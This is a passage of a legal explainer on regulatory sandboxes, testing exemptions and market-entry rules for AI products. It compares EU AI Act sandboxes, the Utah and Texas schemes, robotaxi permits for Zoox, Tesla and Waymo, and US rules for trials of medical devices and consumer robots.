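Lawyers disagree about whether a regulatory sandbox includes exemptions from the law, partly because the term is older than the AI Act. The UK's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016 and could waive some of its own rules for participants, so many people expect exemptions. EU governments still use the word in this wider sense. On 4 December 2026 they agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, and the Council stated that temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply within one, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

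That recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the Commission's explanation that the proposal was for areas not yet covered by EU legislation. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox as a supervised space for testing products before they go on the market, and argues that the proposal could still simplify regulation from the bottom up.

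Three provisions support the view that an AI Act sandbox suspends rules. Under Article 3(57), a supervised test does not trigger the provider's main duties. Article 59 relaxes the data protection principle against freely reusing data collected for another purpose. Article 57(11) requires authorities to use their discretion, within the limits of the law, to support innovation.

The argument that participants are not exempt is stronger for the Act's own requirements. No provision lets an authority exempt a participant from a requirement. The effect of Article 3(57) is not specific to sandboxes, because a test outside one can have it too. Discretion "within the limits of the relevant law" allows an authority to choose among lawful readings and remedies, but not to ignore the text. If participants were exempt from the rules, they would not need protection from fines for breaking them.

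An EU sandbox mostly limits penalties. The duties still apply, with Article 59 as the one clear exception. This matters when someone other than the authority raises a breach. For example, a customer whose contract requires compliance with the AI Act could complain that the company broke it, even though no authority may impose a fine. The Act's prohibited practices also remain banned.

### The implementing regulation and the new deadline

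The Commission had to adopt detailed rules so that sandboxes would work similarly across the EU. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen*, it published a draft on 2 December 2025 and adopted the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day. Guidance written before then, including much of what national authorities have put online, may still describe the rules as pending.

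Under the regulation's recitals, small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge, except for exceptional costs that the authority announces in advance. Those with an office in the EU have priority. Authorities may charge larger companies the actual cost of the services. Data protection authorities supervise any processing of personal data. Authorities should use common criteria and templates, and depart from the templates only when a project strictly requires it.

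The European Commission's superseded draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would have let a system already on the market into a sandbox only if its provider planned to modify it substantially. It would also have required applicants without an EU office to pay a fee and appoint a representative. Companies in either position should check the final articles before they apply.

Each member state must have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. A state can run one jointly with other countries or join an existing one that offers equivalent coverage. Some countries started early, including Spain, which selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in 2025. At that scale, a national sandbox may take a dozen projects at a time, while hundreds of companies might want to apply.

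Since the amendment, the Commission's AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox, but it has no obligation or deadline to do so. The sandbox would cover the systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure) and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small companies and somewhat larger mid-sized ones would have priority, although few of them train their own general-purpose models.

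A developer whose hiring tool runs on the developer's own model could have no sandbox to use until the AI Office opens one. National sandboxes are for systems under national supervision, and this tool probably isn't one of them. In the meantime, the developer's realistic options are to test the tool under Article 60 or to launch it.

The quality of national sandboxes may also vary. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) warns that authorities may have uneven resources and that providers might deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. The common criteria and templates should make it harder to find a less strict one, but they cannot give an understaffed authority more experts. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) also identifies capacity and coordination as challenges, along with attracting providers. Because the legal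 relief is limited, a company that already understands its duties has little reason to apply.

### Utah's mitigation agreements

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement* with a company and the relevant state agencies. The parties negotiate the relief, which can include time to correct a violation before any penalty, lower civil fines, and other terms that suit the technology. The agreement also limits the test, for example by the number and type of users or the area where the company may offer the service.

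As enacted, the law allowed an agreement to last up to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. An applicant had to show that it had the expertise and money to run the test responsibly and a plan to monitor the risks of softer enforcement, and that the likely benefits to consumers could outweigh those risks. Every state rule that the agreement does not expressly change continues to apply.

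The state had announced only a handful of agreements by early 2026. One of the first was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Another let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked more independently.

Utah can relax its own rules on who may renew a prescription, but not federal law. Before a company offers software that renews prescriptions, it must still determine whether the software is a medical device under federal law. An agreement with Utah also gives the company no rights in Nevada.

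### The Texas sandbox

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, set up a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. A participant can test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer if the department finds good cause, without a licence or other state authorisation that it would normally need. The department and every agency whose rules are involved must approve the application.

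Applicants must describe the system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how they will limit harm, and prove that they comply with any applicable federal AI law. Participants report to the department every quarter. The department must report the number of participants to the legislature each year, so official figures should become available.

During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not take punitive action over a rule the state has waived. The state cannot waive federal law or the act's core duties and prohibitions, which include bans on developing AI with intent to incite self-harm or unlawfully discriminate. The department can remove a participant whose system puts the public at undue risk.

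The Texas sandbox gives participants broader legal protection than an EU sandbox, because the state does not hold them to waived rules during the test. The EU authority offers more help with compliance, so the Texas scheme would be a poor substitute for a company that wants a regulator's advice on its risk management.

### The SANDBOX Act proposal

The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal scheme. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to arrange a waiver or modification of federal agency rules that obstruct its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them.

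The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and the bill would treat silence as no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

Supporters argue that federal agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed, and that experience with waivers would show Congress which ones to change. Consumer advocates object that a political office could overrule the agency that knows the risk best. Ten years is also very long for a test, and a product sold under a waiver for that long is in practice subject to different rules.

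The bill is still a proposal, so no company can rely on it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Scheme | Main relief | Maximum length | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandbox | No AI Act fines if the participant follows the plan and guidance | No fixed limit | The Act's duties and prohibitions, other laws, liability for damage |
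| Utah agreement | Negotiated, such as time to correct violations or lower fines | 12 months, plus 12 | All other state law and all federal law |
| Texas sandbox | No state punishment for breaking waived rules | 36 months, longer for good cause | Core duties and bans of the state's AI act, federal law |
| SANDBOX Act (proposal) | Waiver or modification of federal agency rules | 10 years with renewals | Rules outside the waiver |

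### Choosing a route

In the EU, a sandbox is worth considering if a company does not know how the law applies to its system, because a sandbox mainly offers guidance from the authority. If the company understands the law but does not know whether the system works on real people, a test under Article 60 is usually quicker. If it knows both, it should complete the conformity assessment and launch.

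| | EU sandbox | Test outside a sandbox | Launch with full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before starting | Up to three months for a decision, then time to agree the plan | Normally 30 days after submitting the testing plan | As long as the conformity assessment takes |
| Main costs | Staff time with the authority, fees for larger companies, close scrutiny | Consent, oversight and reversible outputs | All documentation and assessment before any income |
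| Main benefit | Guidance, protection from some fines, exit report | Real-world evidence sooner | Ordinary sales with no end date |
| Main danger | No place available, or delay | No special protection from fines | Expensive changes if the system performs badly |

Before December 2027, using a sandbox or running a test under Article 60 gives a company less protection than it would after that date, and can make the company lose the grace period for existing systems.

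American companies should first identify which rule, if any, blocks their product. Often none does, and a sandbox application would only delay the launch. If the obstacle is a state licensing rule and the company can test in Utah or Texas, a state sandbox may solve the problem there. A state sandbox cannot lift a federal rule, so a company blocked by one needs whatever exemption the federal law provides, as carmakers do for vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards.

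### Example: checking housing benefit claims

A small Austrian company builds software that recommends which housing benefit claims a city should approve. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the software is probably high-risk. The company is unsure how much explanation caseworkers need, and it wants to train the system on data from 80,000 closed claims, which the city collected only to pay benefits.

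This is a good case for a sandbox because the company has a real legal question and the reuse of old claims falls within the public services field of Article 59. The company applies in September 2027, and the authority admits it in December. They agree on the plan in January 2028, with the data protection authority involved. From February to April, the company trains the system on the old claims in a separate environment.

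From May to July, caseworkers in one district see the software's recommendations on new claims. This phase needs its own legal basis for using the data. Under the plan, each claimant consents, a caseworker makes every decision, and a second caseworker reviews every refusal. The authority issues its exit report in September.

The supervised test is over and the company has not completed the conformity assessment, so the city may not keep using the software. Under the recitals of Regulation 2026/2487, leaving a sandbox does not approve a system for the market or create a presumption that it complies. The company can use the exit report as evidence in the assessment. If the company completes the assessment in November, the city can resume using the software then.

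The company can truthfully write in its sales material that it took part in the sandbox, but "approved by the regulator" would be false. A similar claim is risky in the United States, because federal law prohibits deceptive advertising and a state's agreement to relax enforcement does not certify that a product is safe.

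## Automated vehicles: test permits, exemptions and paid rides

Vehicle law separates testing from service in more detail than the law on any other product, and robotaxi companies often run several stages at once. In late November 2026, Amazon's Zoox, whose car has no steering wheel, was carrying employees and their families and friends in Santa Monica, early riders in San Francisco and paying passengers in Las Vegas (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). The permissions it needs in each city depend mainly on who rides and whether anyone pays.

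### The federal ban on non-compliant vehicles

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and do not need approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may investigate afterwards. Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits manufacturing for sale, selling, offering for sale, importing or introducing into interstate commerce any vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks certification.

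The ban does not require a sale, so NHTSA applies it even to companies that only drive their own cars on public roads. Zoox needed an exemption even though, according to its application, it owned its fleet, sold no vehicles to third parties and kept them all under its direct control. These restrictions do not cover driving on a closed course.

A company that keeps its cars may be subject to the ban in Section 30112 for longer than one that sells them. The ban on selling a vehicle or introducing it into commerce stops applying once someone has bought the vehicle in good faith for a purpose other than resale. A robotaxi maker that runs its own fleet never makes that first sale, so on the plain wording the ban continues to cover its cars.

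The federal standards do not yet regulate how well software drives, so a company that adds sensors and computers to a certified car needs no federal exemption if the required equipment still works. This is the case for Waymo's modified Jaguars. Zoox needed an exemption because its car lacks required equipment such as a brake pedal, mirrors and windshield wipers. NHTSA can still seek a recall if a car's software makes it unsafe.

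### Federal exemptions for testing and demonstrations

Congress added a testing exemption, section 30112(b)(10), in December 2015. A manufacturer may introduce a non-compliant vehicle into interstate commerce solely for testing or evaluation if it agrees not to sell the vehicle or offer it for sale afterwards. The manufacturer does not have to apply to NHTSA for each test.

The exemption is open only to companies that had distributed certified vehicles in the United States, and filed their identification details with the government, before it became law on 4 December 2015. Ford and Tesla had been selling certified cars for years by then, but Zoox had not, and no new company can qualify. Newcomers must therefore ask permission for tests that established carmakers can run on their own.

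Newcomers can apply to NHTSA for an exemption under section 30114(a), which covers research, demonstrations and a few other purposes. NHTSA had long granted these exemptions only for imported vehicles, under Part 591 of its regulations. Between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. A company that built the same prototype in California could not use this import programme.

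In April 2025 NHTSA opened its demonstration exemptions to US-built automated vehicles, reasoning that the statute does not mention where a vehicle comes from. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025) announced in August that Zoox had received the first exemption for US-built vehicles. NHTSA had not yet written permanent procedures for domestic vehicles, so it decided Zoox's application directly under the statute.

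The conditions that NHTSA (2025) set in its letter to Zoox are a good guide to what a supervised demonstration involves:

- Zoox could not sell the cars, transfer possession of them or charge revenue-generating fares;
- the exemption covered only the individual vehicles on an attached list, so another car of the same model needed its own permission;
- the cars could run only in named areas of Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, and not in heavy rain, fog or strong winds;
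- no more than 50 could operate at once until Zoox had reported on a full month of driving, supplied safety data and met the agency;
- a trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to stop any car;
- Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day and send a wider report every month.

NHTSA allowed members of the public to ride, provided that Zoox told them about the exemption before they boarded. It counted anyone who was not an employee or agent of the company as a member of the public, so employees' relatives had to be told too.

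The permission lasted one year. Within 15 days of its end, Zoox had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the cars, or certify that they would stay off public roads. A company cannot build up a fleet under a demonstration exemption and then gradually start using it for ordinary business.

### Part 555 and commercial service

To sell non-compliant cars or charge for rides in them, a company needs a temporary exemption under section 30113, which NHTSA administers through Part 555 of its regulations. Before granting one, NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The applicant must also satisfy one of four grounds. The ground that best suits robotaxis is that complying with a standard would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

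Exemptions on safety grounds cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and last up to two years, and the company can apply to renew them. A separate hardship exemption for small manufacturers can last up to three years.

The statute caps the number of vehicles "to be sold", which fits robotaxis poorly because their makers normally keep them. NHTSA has not treated this as a loophole, and its exemption for Zoox limits commercial deployment to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lamps and crash protection.

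NHTSA also kept control over how Zoox uses the vehicles. Under the exemption, the agency issues "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the driving system matures. The approval is therefore closer to a supervised licence than to ordinary certification, which lets a carmaker sell a car for use on any road.

Zoox's new exemption took effect four days before its demonstration exemption expired. A company in the same position should plan the move from one exemption to the other early. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Zoox is the first company to receive an exemption under the process that NHTSA streamlined in 2025. NHTSA still has to consult the public under the faster process.

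A second change in July 2026, an interim final rule, lets NHTSA's administrator extend a Part 555 exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Companies with existing test fleets can now move prototypes from demonstrations to paid service if the agency agrees.

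A House bill introduced in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, proposed raising the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year, but NHTSA was still applying the 2,500 limit when it approved Zoox's application. The agency is also rewriting the standards. It has proposed changes to the rules on brakes, windshield wiping, gear shifting and tyre placards, and plans changes to those on lighting, mirrors and controls. It expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once this work is complete.

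### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which lack a permanent steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Tesla certified that the vehicles met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000.

Zoox certified its own car in 2022. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to seek an exemption.

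The dispute is over the meaning of "applicable". Tesla's reasoning is not public, but NHTSA is examining whether the company decided that some standards do not apply to a car without a human driver. That view has some merit, because the standards assume a driver, and it is odd to require a convenient pedal when there is no driver to use it.

The text conflicts with Tesla's position on at least one point, however. As Rivers (2026) notes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Standard 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes. NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of the same standard and is now amending it, which suggests that the agency thinks the standard already applies to driverless cars. NHTSA says existing standards remain in force until it finishes the amendments.

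NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. It asked, among other things, whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its whole response confidential.

If Tesla is right, it avoids the cap, the public comments and the operating conditions that Zoox accepted. If it is wrong, it has introduced non-compliant vehicles into interstate commerce, and each one is a separate violation. A smaller company would find that risk hard to bear. Finishing the new brake standard would help Tesla with future cars, but the agency would still judge existing cars by the standards in force when Tesla made them.

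### Testing and deployment in California

A federal exemption does not give a company permission to operate in a state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. Its regulations define testing and deployment by who operates the car, for what purpose, and whether payment is involved.

| | Testing | Deployment |
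|---|---|---|
| Who operates the car | The manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees | Can include members of the public |
| Purpose | To assess, demonstrate and validate the technology | Sale, lease, transport for a fee, or other commercial availability outside a testing programme |
| Passengers from outside the company | Allowed, if the ride is free | Allowed |
| Fares | Not allowed | Allowed, with a passenger-service permit |

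A rider who calls a driverless car and enters a destination is a passenger, not its operator, so members of the public can ride during a test. But the manufacturer may not charge them or receive compensation for the ride. The testing permit would not cover trips that a hotel paid for, even if its guests paid nothing.

This definition is much clearer than the EU tests for placing on the market, where payment does not settle the question. A robotaxi company in California can usually tell from its accounts whether it has left the testing stage. The rule is somewhat crude, because a thousand free rides a day expose the public to the same risk as a thousand paid ones. California addresses this by closely regulating driverless testing, which has a separate permit and safety conditions.

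Carrying passengers is a transport service as well as a test, so it also comes under the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission's pilot permits let a company carry the public for free, and its deployment permits allow fares. Both types are available with or without a safety driver. In July 2026, Zoox could already charge for rides under federal law, but it still needed driverless deployment permits from both state agencies to do so in California (Alvarez, 2026, *Zoox is cleared to charge for the robotaxi rides*). It therefore started its paid service in Las Vegas.

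State rules also depend on federal ones. Zoox (2025) asked the CPUC for relief from inspections of wipers, mirrors and a steering-wheel horn, none of which its car has. It argued that California excuses autonomous vehicles from such equipment rules as long as they comply with federal regulations. A company that loses a dispute with NHTSA over certification could therefore put its state permissions at risk too.

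The commission can decide separately whether an existing service may expand. In August 2026 it approved Waymo's expansion across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and its new service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). By then, Waymo had been charging passengers in Los Angeles for more than two years.

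### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

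Waymo was long past the testing stage by then. Under ordinary product law, the authorities' main tools would have been an investigation and a recall, and a recall requires a defect or a breach of a standard. A permit gives the state a quicker remedy because it covers only certain roads and conditions. California could remove freeways from Waymo's permit without deciding whether the cars were defective, and without ending a service that gives more than half a million rides a week nationally.

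Cities have far less power because the state issues the permits. Santa Monica's council instead used nuisance law, and in November 2025 it declared the overnight operation of two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance after neighbours complained about noise, glare and queues in the alleys. A judge barred overnight operations in July 2026, but an appeal court suspended that order in September.

### Approval and testing in the EU

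US carmakers certify their own cars, but in the EU a national approval authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell, register or bring into service vehicles of that type. Each car then needs a certificate confirming that it matches the approved type. Because the rule covers entry into service, a maker that runs its own taxi fleet also needs approval. In the EU, a dispute like the one over the Cybercab would normally arise before the first paid ride.

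Since 2022, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set detailed rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Cars without ordinary driver controls can use a small-series scheme that relaxes some of the usual vehicle requirements but limits each vehicle type to 1,500 EU registrations a year.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. The Commission reasoned that UN rules on steering and braking now allow such cars to meet the ordinary approval requirements, because a person can also drive them. Robotaxis without a steering wheel remain subject to the limit. The EU limit applies to each vehicle type, while the American cap applies to the manufacturer's exemption, so a company with two approved types could in principle register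 3,000 cars a year in the EU.

EU approval law leaves permission for road tests to the member states, and Article 60a of the AI Act also relies on national frameworks. Germany has one of the more developed systems, under which the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can permit an unapproved vehicle on public roads solely for testing. During tests of a driverless function, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle throughout. Regular driverless service requires vehicle approval and an operating area that the responsible state authority has approved. The supervisor can then work remotely.

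### Example: 50 cars without steering wheels

A new company has built 50 identical cars in California with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It wants to start with its own staff, then offer free rides to the public, and finally charge. The table shows what it would need to run this fleet in San Francisco or in Hamburg.

| Stage | US federal | California | EU and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee rides | Demonstration or research exemption listing all 50 cars | DMV driverless testing permit | KBA testing permit |
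| Free public rides | The same exemption, if it covers public riders | The same DMV permit and a CPUC driverless pilot permit | Testing permit, if its terms allow public passengers |
| Paid rides | Part 555 exemption | DMV deployment permit and CPUC driverless deployment permit | Type approval, approved operating area and passenger transport permit |

To give its employees rides from March 2027, the company applies to NHTSA for permission to run all 50 cars. It cannot use the 2015 testing exemption because it had sold no cars by then. An established carmaker could use that exemption instead of applying. California's permit for testing with a driver would not help, because nobody could drive the car from inside. The company normally needs no CPUC permit to carry its own staff for free.

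The company should decide at this point whether families and friends will ride too. Under the definition NHTSA used for Zoox, they are members of the public. If so, the company should include them in its federal application and ask the CPUC whether it needs the pilot permit before they ride.

**Free public rides begin in July 2027.** If the first application covered only employees, the company must ask NHTSA to change the terms. Zoox's letter advised allowing at least 45 days for such requests. The California testing permit remains valid because passengers don't pay, and the CPUC pilot permit covers the passengers.

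In September a football club offers the company $20,000 to provide rides for fans after matches. The fans would travel free, but the company would receive compensation, so it cannot accept under its California testing permit. The federal ban on revenue-generating fares is worded differently, and the company might be able to argue that it doesn't apply, but the state rule clearly prohibits the deal.

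To offer paid rides from March 2028, the company needs a Part 555 exemption, even though its 50 cars are far below the annual cap of 2,500. It should apply by the spring of 2027, before public rides begin, and submit results from the demonstration to support the application as they arrive. It must also ask NHTSA to include the existing cars, since it built them before any exemption. If the agency refuses, the company will need 50 new cars for paid service.

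A company needs both California deployment permits before it can charge for rides there. If it gets the federal exemption first, it can charge in another state whose rules allow it, as Zoox did in Nevada, while its San Francisco rides remain free. It will have to move some of its cars or build more, and the terms of its federal exemption must cover the new area.

If the demonstration exemption runs for one year from March 2027 and the Part 555 exemption has not been granted by the time the first ends, all 50 cars have to leave public roads, including those that carry only employees. The company should ask for an extension well before the end date.

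The company could also certify the cars itself, as Tesla did, without seeking either federal exemption. It would still need every California permit, and the DMV requires a vehicle either to meet the federal standards or to have an exemption from them. The company would have difficulty showing that its cars meet the standards while a federal investigation is unresolved.

If the same fleet operates in Hamburg, the KBA permit covers employee rides. It is less clear whether it covers free public rides, because a testing permit allows use only for testing. Rides for a small group of invited people who report on each trip fit that purpose much better than rides that anyone in the city can book through an app.

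Before it charges fares, the company needs approval of the driving system and of the vehicle type. The fleet would use 50 of the 1,500 small-series registrations allowed for that type in the year. US exemptions do not count in this process, and cars built to US specifications may need changes to their lights, glass or electronics. The company would also need Hamburg's approval of the area where the cars will run and a permit under German passenger transport law. Once it has these, the supervisors who had to accompany the test cars can move to a control room.

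## Trials of medical devices, consumer robots and workplace robots in the United States

Robotaxi companies deal mainly with one federal agency, which has exemptions designed for their product, but a company testing another kind of AI product in the United States may deal with up to four agencies, whose rules have little in common. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a formal study before a company tries an unapproved diagnostic tool on patients. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) usually requires nothing before a company places a robot in a home, but it can act afterward. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates robots' radios, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers whose staff work beside robots.

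### When a medical device enters commercial distribution

A company must notify the FDA before it introduces most moderate-risk devices into interstate commerce for commercial distribution, and it needs full approval for most of the riskiest ones. Commercial distribution covers only devices that someone holds or offers for sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for device registration exclude distribution under an approved exemption for research, as well as transfers within a corporate group. They also exclude a foreign company's sales if it neither imports the device into the United States nor offers it for import.

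Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, with some exceptions that Congress added in 2016. One exception covers tools that advise doctors and let them check the basis for each recommendation. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that looks for tumours on chest scans is a device.

A company that lends such a program to a hospital for free, without offering it for sale, would gain little by arguing that it has not begun commercial distribution. A new kind of device falls by default into the FDA's highest risk class, and federal law prohibits shipping a device in that class without approval or a research exemption, even if it is not for sale.

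Hospitals that write software for their own patients have more freedom. They do not hold the software for sale, and licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts people who make devices solely for research, teaching or analysis and do not distribute them commercially. Hospitals in the EU must meet more conditions for in-house devices.

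### Trying diagnostic software on patients

An *investigational device exemption* allows a company to ship an unapproved device for a study of its safety or effectiveness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the company does not need premarket notification or approval for the study. Most manufacturing rules do not apply either, although those on design and development can apply.

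The first thing the company must do depends mainly on whether the device presents a *significant risk*, meaning a potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The definition lists implants, life-supporting devices and devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment. Software for detecting tumours is clearly important in diagnosis, so the decision depends on how much harm an error could cause in the particular study.

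The most cautious way for a hospital to try the chest-scan program is to run it on new scans while radiologists read them as usual and never see its output. Such a study probably needs no exemption from the FDA. The rules don't require one for a diagnostic study if the test is noninvasive, requires no risky sampling, puts no energy into the patient, and leads to no diagnosis without confirmation by an established method. The program adds no radiation because the patients would have had the scans anyway. An ethics board must still review the study under the FDA's separate rules on human research, but it can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study meets certain other conditions.

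In a second design, radiologists see the program's warnings and read the flagged scans first. They still read every scan, but a patient whose tumour the program missed may wait a day longer. If the ethics board agrees that this is not a significant risk, the company does not have to apply to the FDA. It must still label the program as investigational, obtain informed consent, monitor the study and keep records.

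The third design lets the program clear scans that no radiologist reads. A missed tumour could kill someone, so the company must apply to the FDA with its study plan and earlier results. The study can start once the FDA approves it, or 30 days after the FDA receives the application if the agency hasn't objected. The FDA can also require an application for a study that the company and the ethics board considered low-risk.

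Frequent software updates are hard to fit into an approved study. The plan must describe each change the company expects to make to the device. The company can also make a change in response to what it learns during the study and notify the FDA within five working days, as long as the change does not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation. Most larger changes need approval first. A company that intends to retrain its model every month should say so in the original plan.

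Restrictions on charging and promotion rule out many commercial pilots. A company may not promote or test-market an investigational device, or claim that it is safe or effective for the use under study. It may charge participants or investigators only enough to recover its costs. A company therefore may not pilot an uncleared device to find out what hospitals will pay, even with an ethics board's approval. These restrictions do not normally apply when a hospital tries a cleared device for its cleared use.

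A company that has run a clinical investigation in the EU can submit the data to the FDA if the study followed good clinical practice. It must state that the device tested was identical to the one in its submission or describe the differences, so it should keep a copy of the exact model version it tested.

### The court decision on laboratory-developed tests

The device rules apply to products, and a 2025 court decision limited how far the FDA can extend them to services. A *laboratory-developed test* is one that a clinical laboratory designs and performs itself, such as a genetic test for cancer risk. For decades the FDA mostly chose not to regulate these tests. In May 2024 it issued a rule that treated them as medical devices, with requirements phased in over four years. It estimated the rule would affect about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories.

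On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. According to Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the judge started from the statutory definition of a device, which lists only physical objects, such as instruments, machines and implants. A laboratory uses devices to perform a test, but it provides the doctor with a professional service. The judge compared this to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is.

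The FDA had argued that a laboratory's instruments and chemicals work together as a test system, which is a device no matter who assembles it. The judge answered that the FDA had confused a test kit packaged for sale with a collection of tools that professionals use in their work. By the FDA's reasoning, a surgeon who operates with instruments and sutures would be a device manufacturer.

A separate federal law on clinical laboratories supported the judge's view, because Congress had used it to regulate the accuracy of laboratory work. The FDA replied that laboratory law covers how well staff perform a test, while device law covers whether the test's design produces clinically valid results. Since the decision, no federal rule has required most laboratories to show that a new test they developed detects the disease it is meant to detect, so the FDA was right about the practical consequence.

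The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA removed the rule from its regulations. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) puts the savings from removing it at about $1.4 billion a year and the lost benefits at about $3.7 billion, although the ranges of the two estimates overlap. The judge decided the case on the FDA's legal authority, so the balance of costs and benefits did not affect the ruling.

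Papagiannopoulos thinks companies could use the same reasoning in disputes over AI and other diagnostic software. The broadest version of the argument, that software cannot be a device because it is not a physical object, is weak. Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition in 2016, which would have been pointless if the definition covered no software. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow its reasoning.

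A narrower version of this argument is more likely to succeed. A hospital laboratory that writes software to help its own pathologists read biopsy slides, and uses it only in a test it performs itself, can plausibly say that it provides a service. It could then offer the test to patients without an FDA study. But if it sells the software to another hospital, it is selling a product.

An AI company might try to have its work treated as a service by running its own certified laboratory and selling results instead of software. That position is harder to defend if no professional exercises judgement, because the judge's examples all involved people with professional training. The legal status of a test that an AI company and a hospital develop together is also uncertain, because the judge described tests developed and performed within a single laboratory and did not explain what happens when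 two organisations share the work.

### Free trials in people's homes

The Consumer Product Safety Act applies to trials in homes even if nobody pays. The U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title defines a *consumer product* as an article produced or distributed for sale to a consumer or for a consumer's personal use, in a home, a school or elsewhere. A household robot lent for free is distributed for personal use. The definition excludes motor vehicles, medical devices and articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use.

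A company that sends a free test robot from Ohio to a family in Kentucky has probably engaged in *distribution in commerce*, which does not require a sale. Keeping the trial within one state is unlikely to help, because the statute's definition of commerce also covers trade and transport that affect interstate trade. The company could argue that lending a prototype is not distribution, and this argument would be more convincing if its engineer brought the robot each morning and took it away each evening.

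Consumer product law does not require general approval before a sale or a trial. The CPSC has mandatory standards for particular products and hazards, but few are specific to robots. The rules are stricter for products for children aged 12 or under. The maker must have the product tested by an independent laboratory against any applicable safety rules before distributing it. Labelling a toy robot "14+" does not avoid this requirement if the label is unreasonable.

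After distributing a robot, the company must tell the CPSC immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC regulations normally allow 24 hours to report, after a short investigation if the facts are unclear. The CPSC can then negotiate a recall or order one after a hearing. The Act does not require signed consent from the family, a test plan or a time limit, all of which many medical studies require.

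### The radio inside the robot

Nearly every modern robot has a radio transmitter, so the FCC's rules apply in hospitals, homes and warehouses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*, nobody may market a radio device without the required authorisation. Marketing includes advertising a device for sale or lease and shipping it for those purposes. The rules also restrict operating a device, so a company cannot avoid them by lending robots for free.

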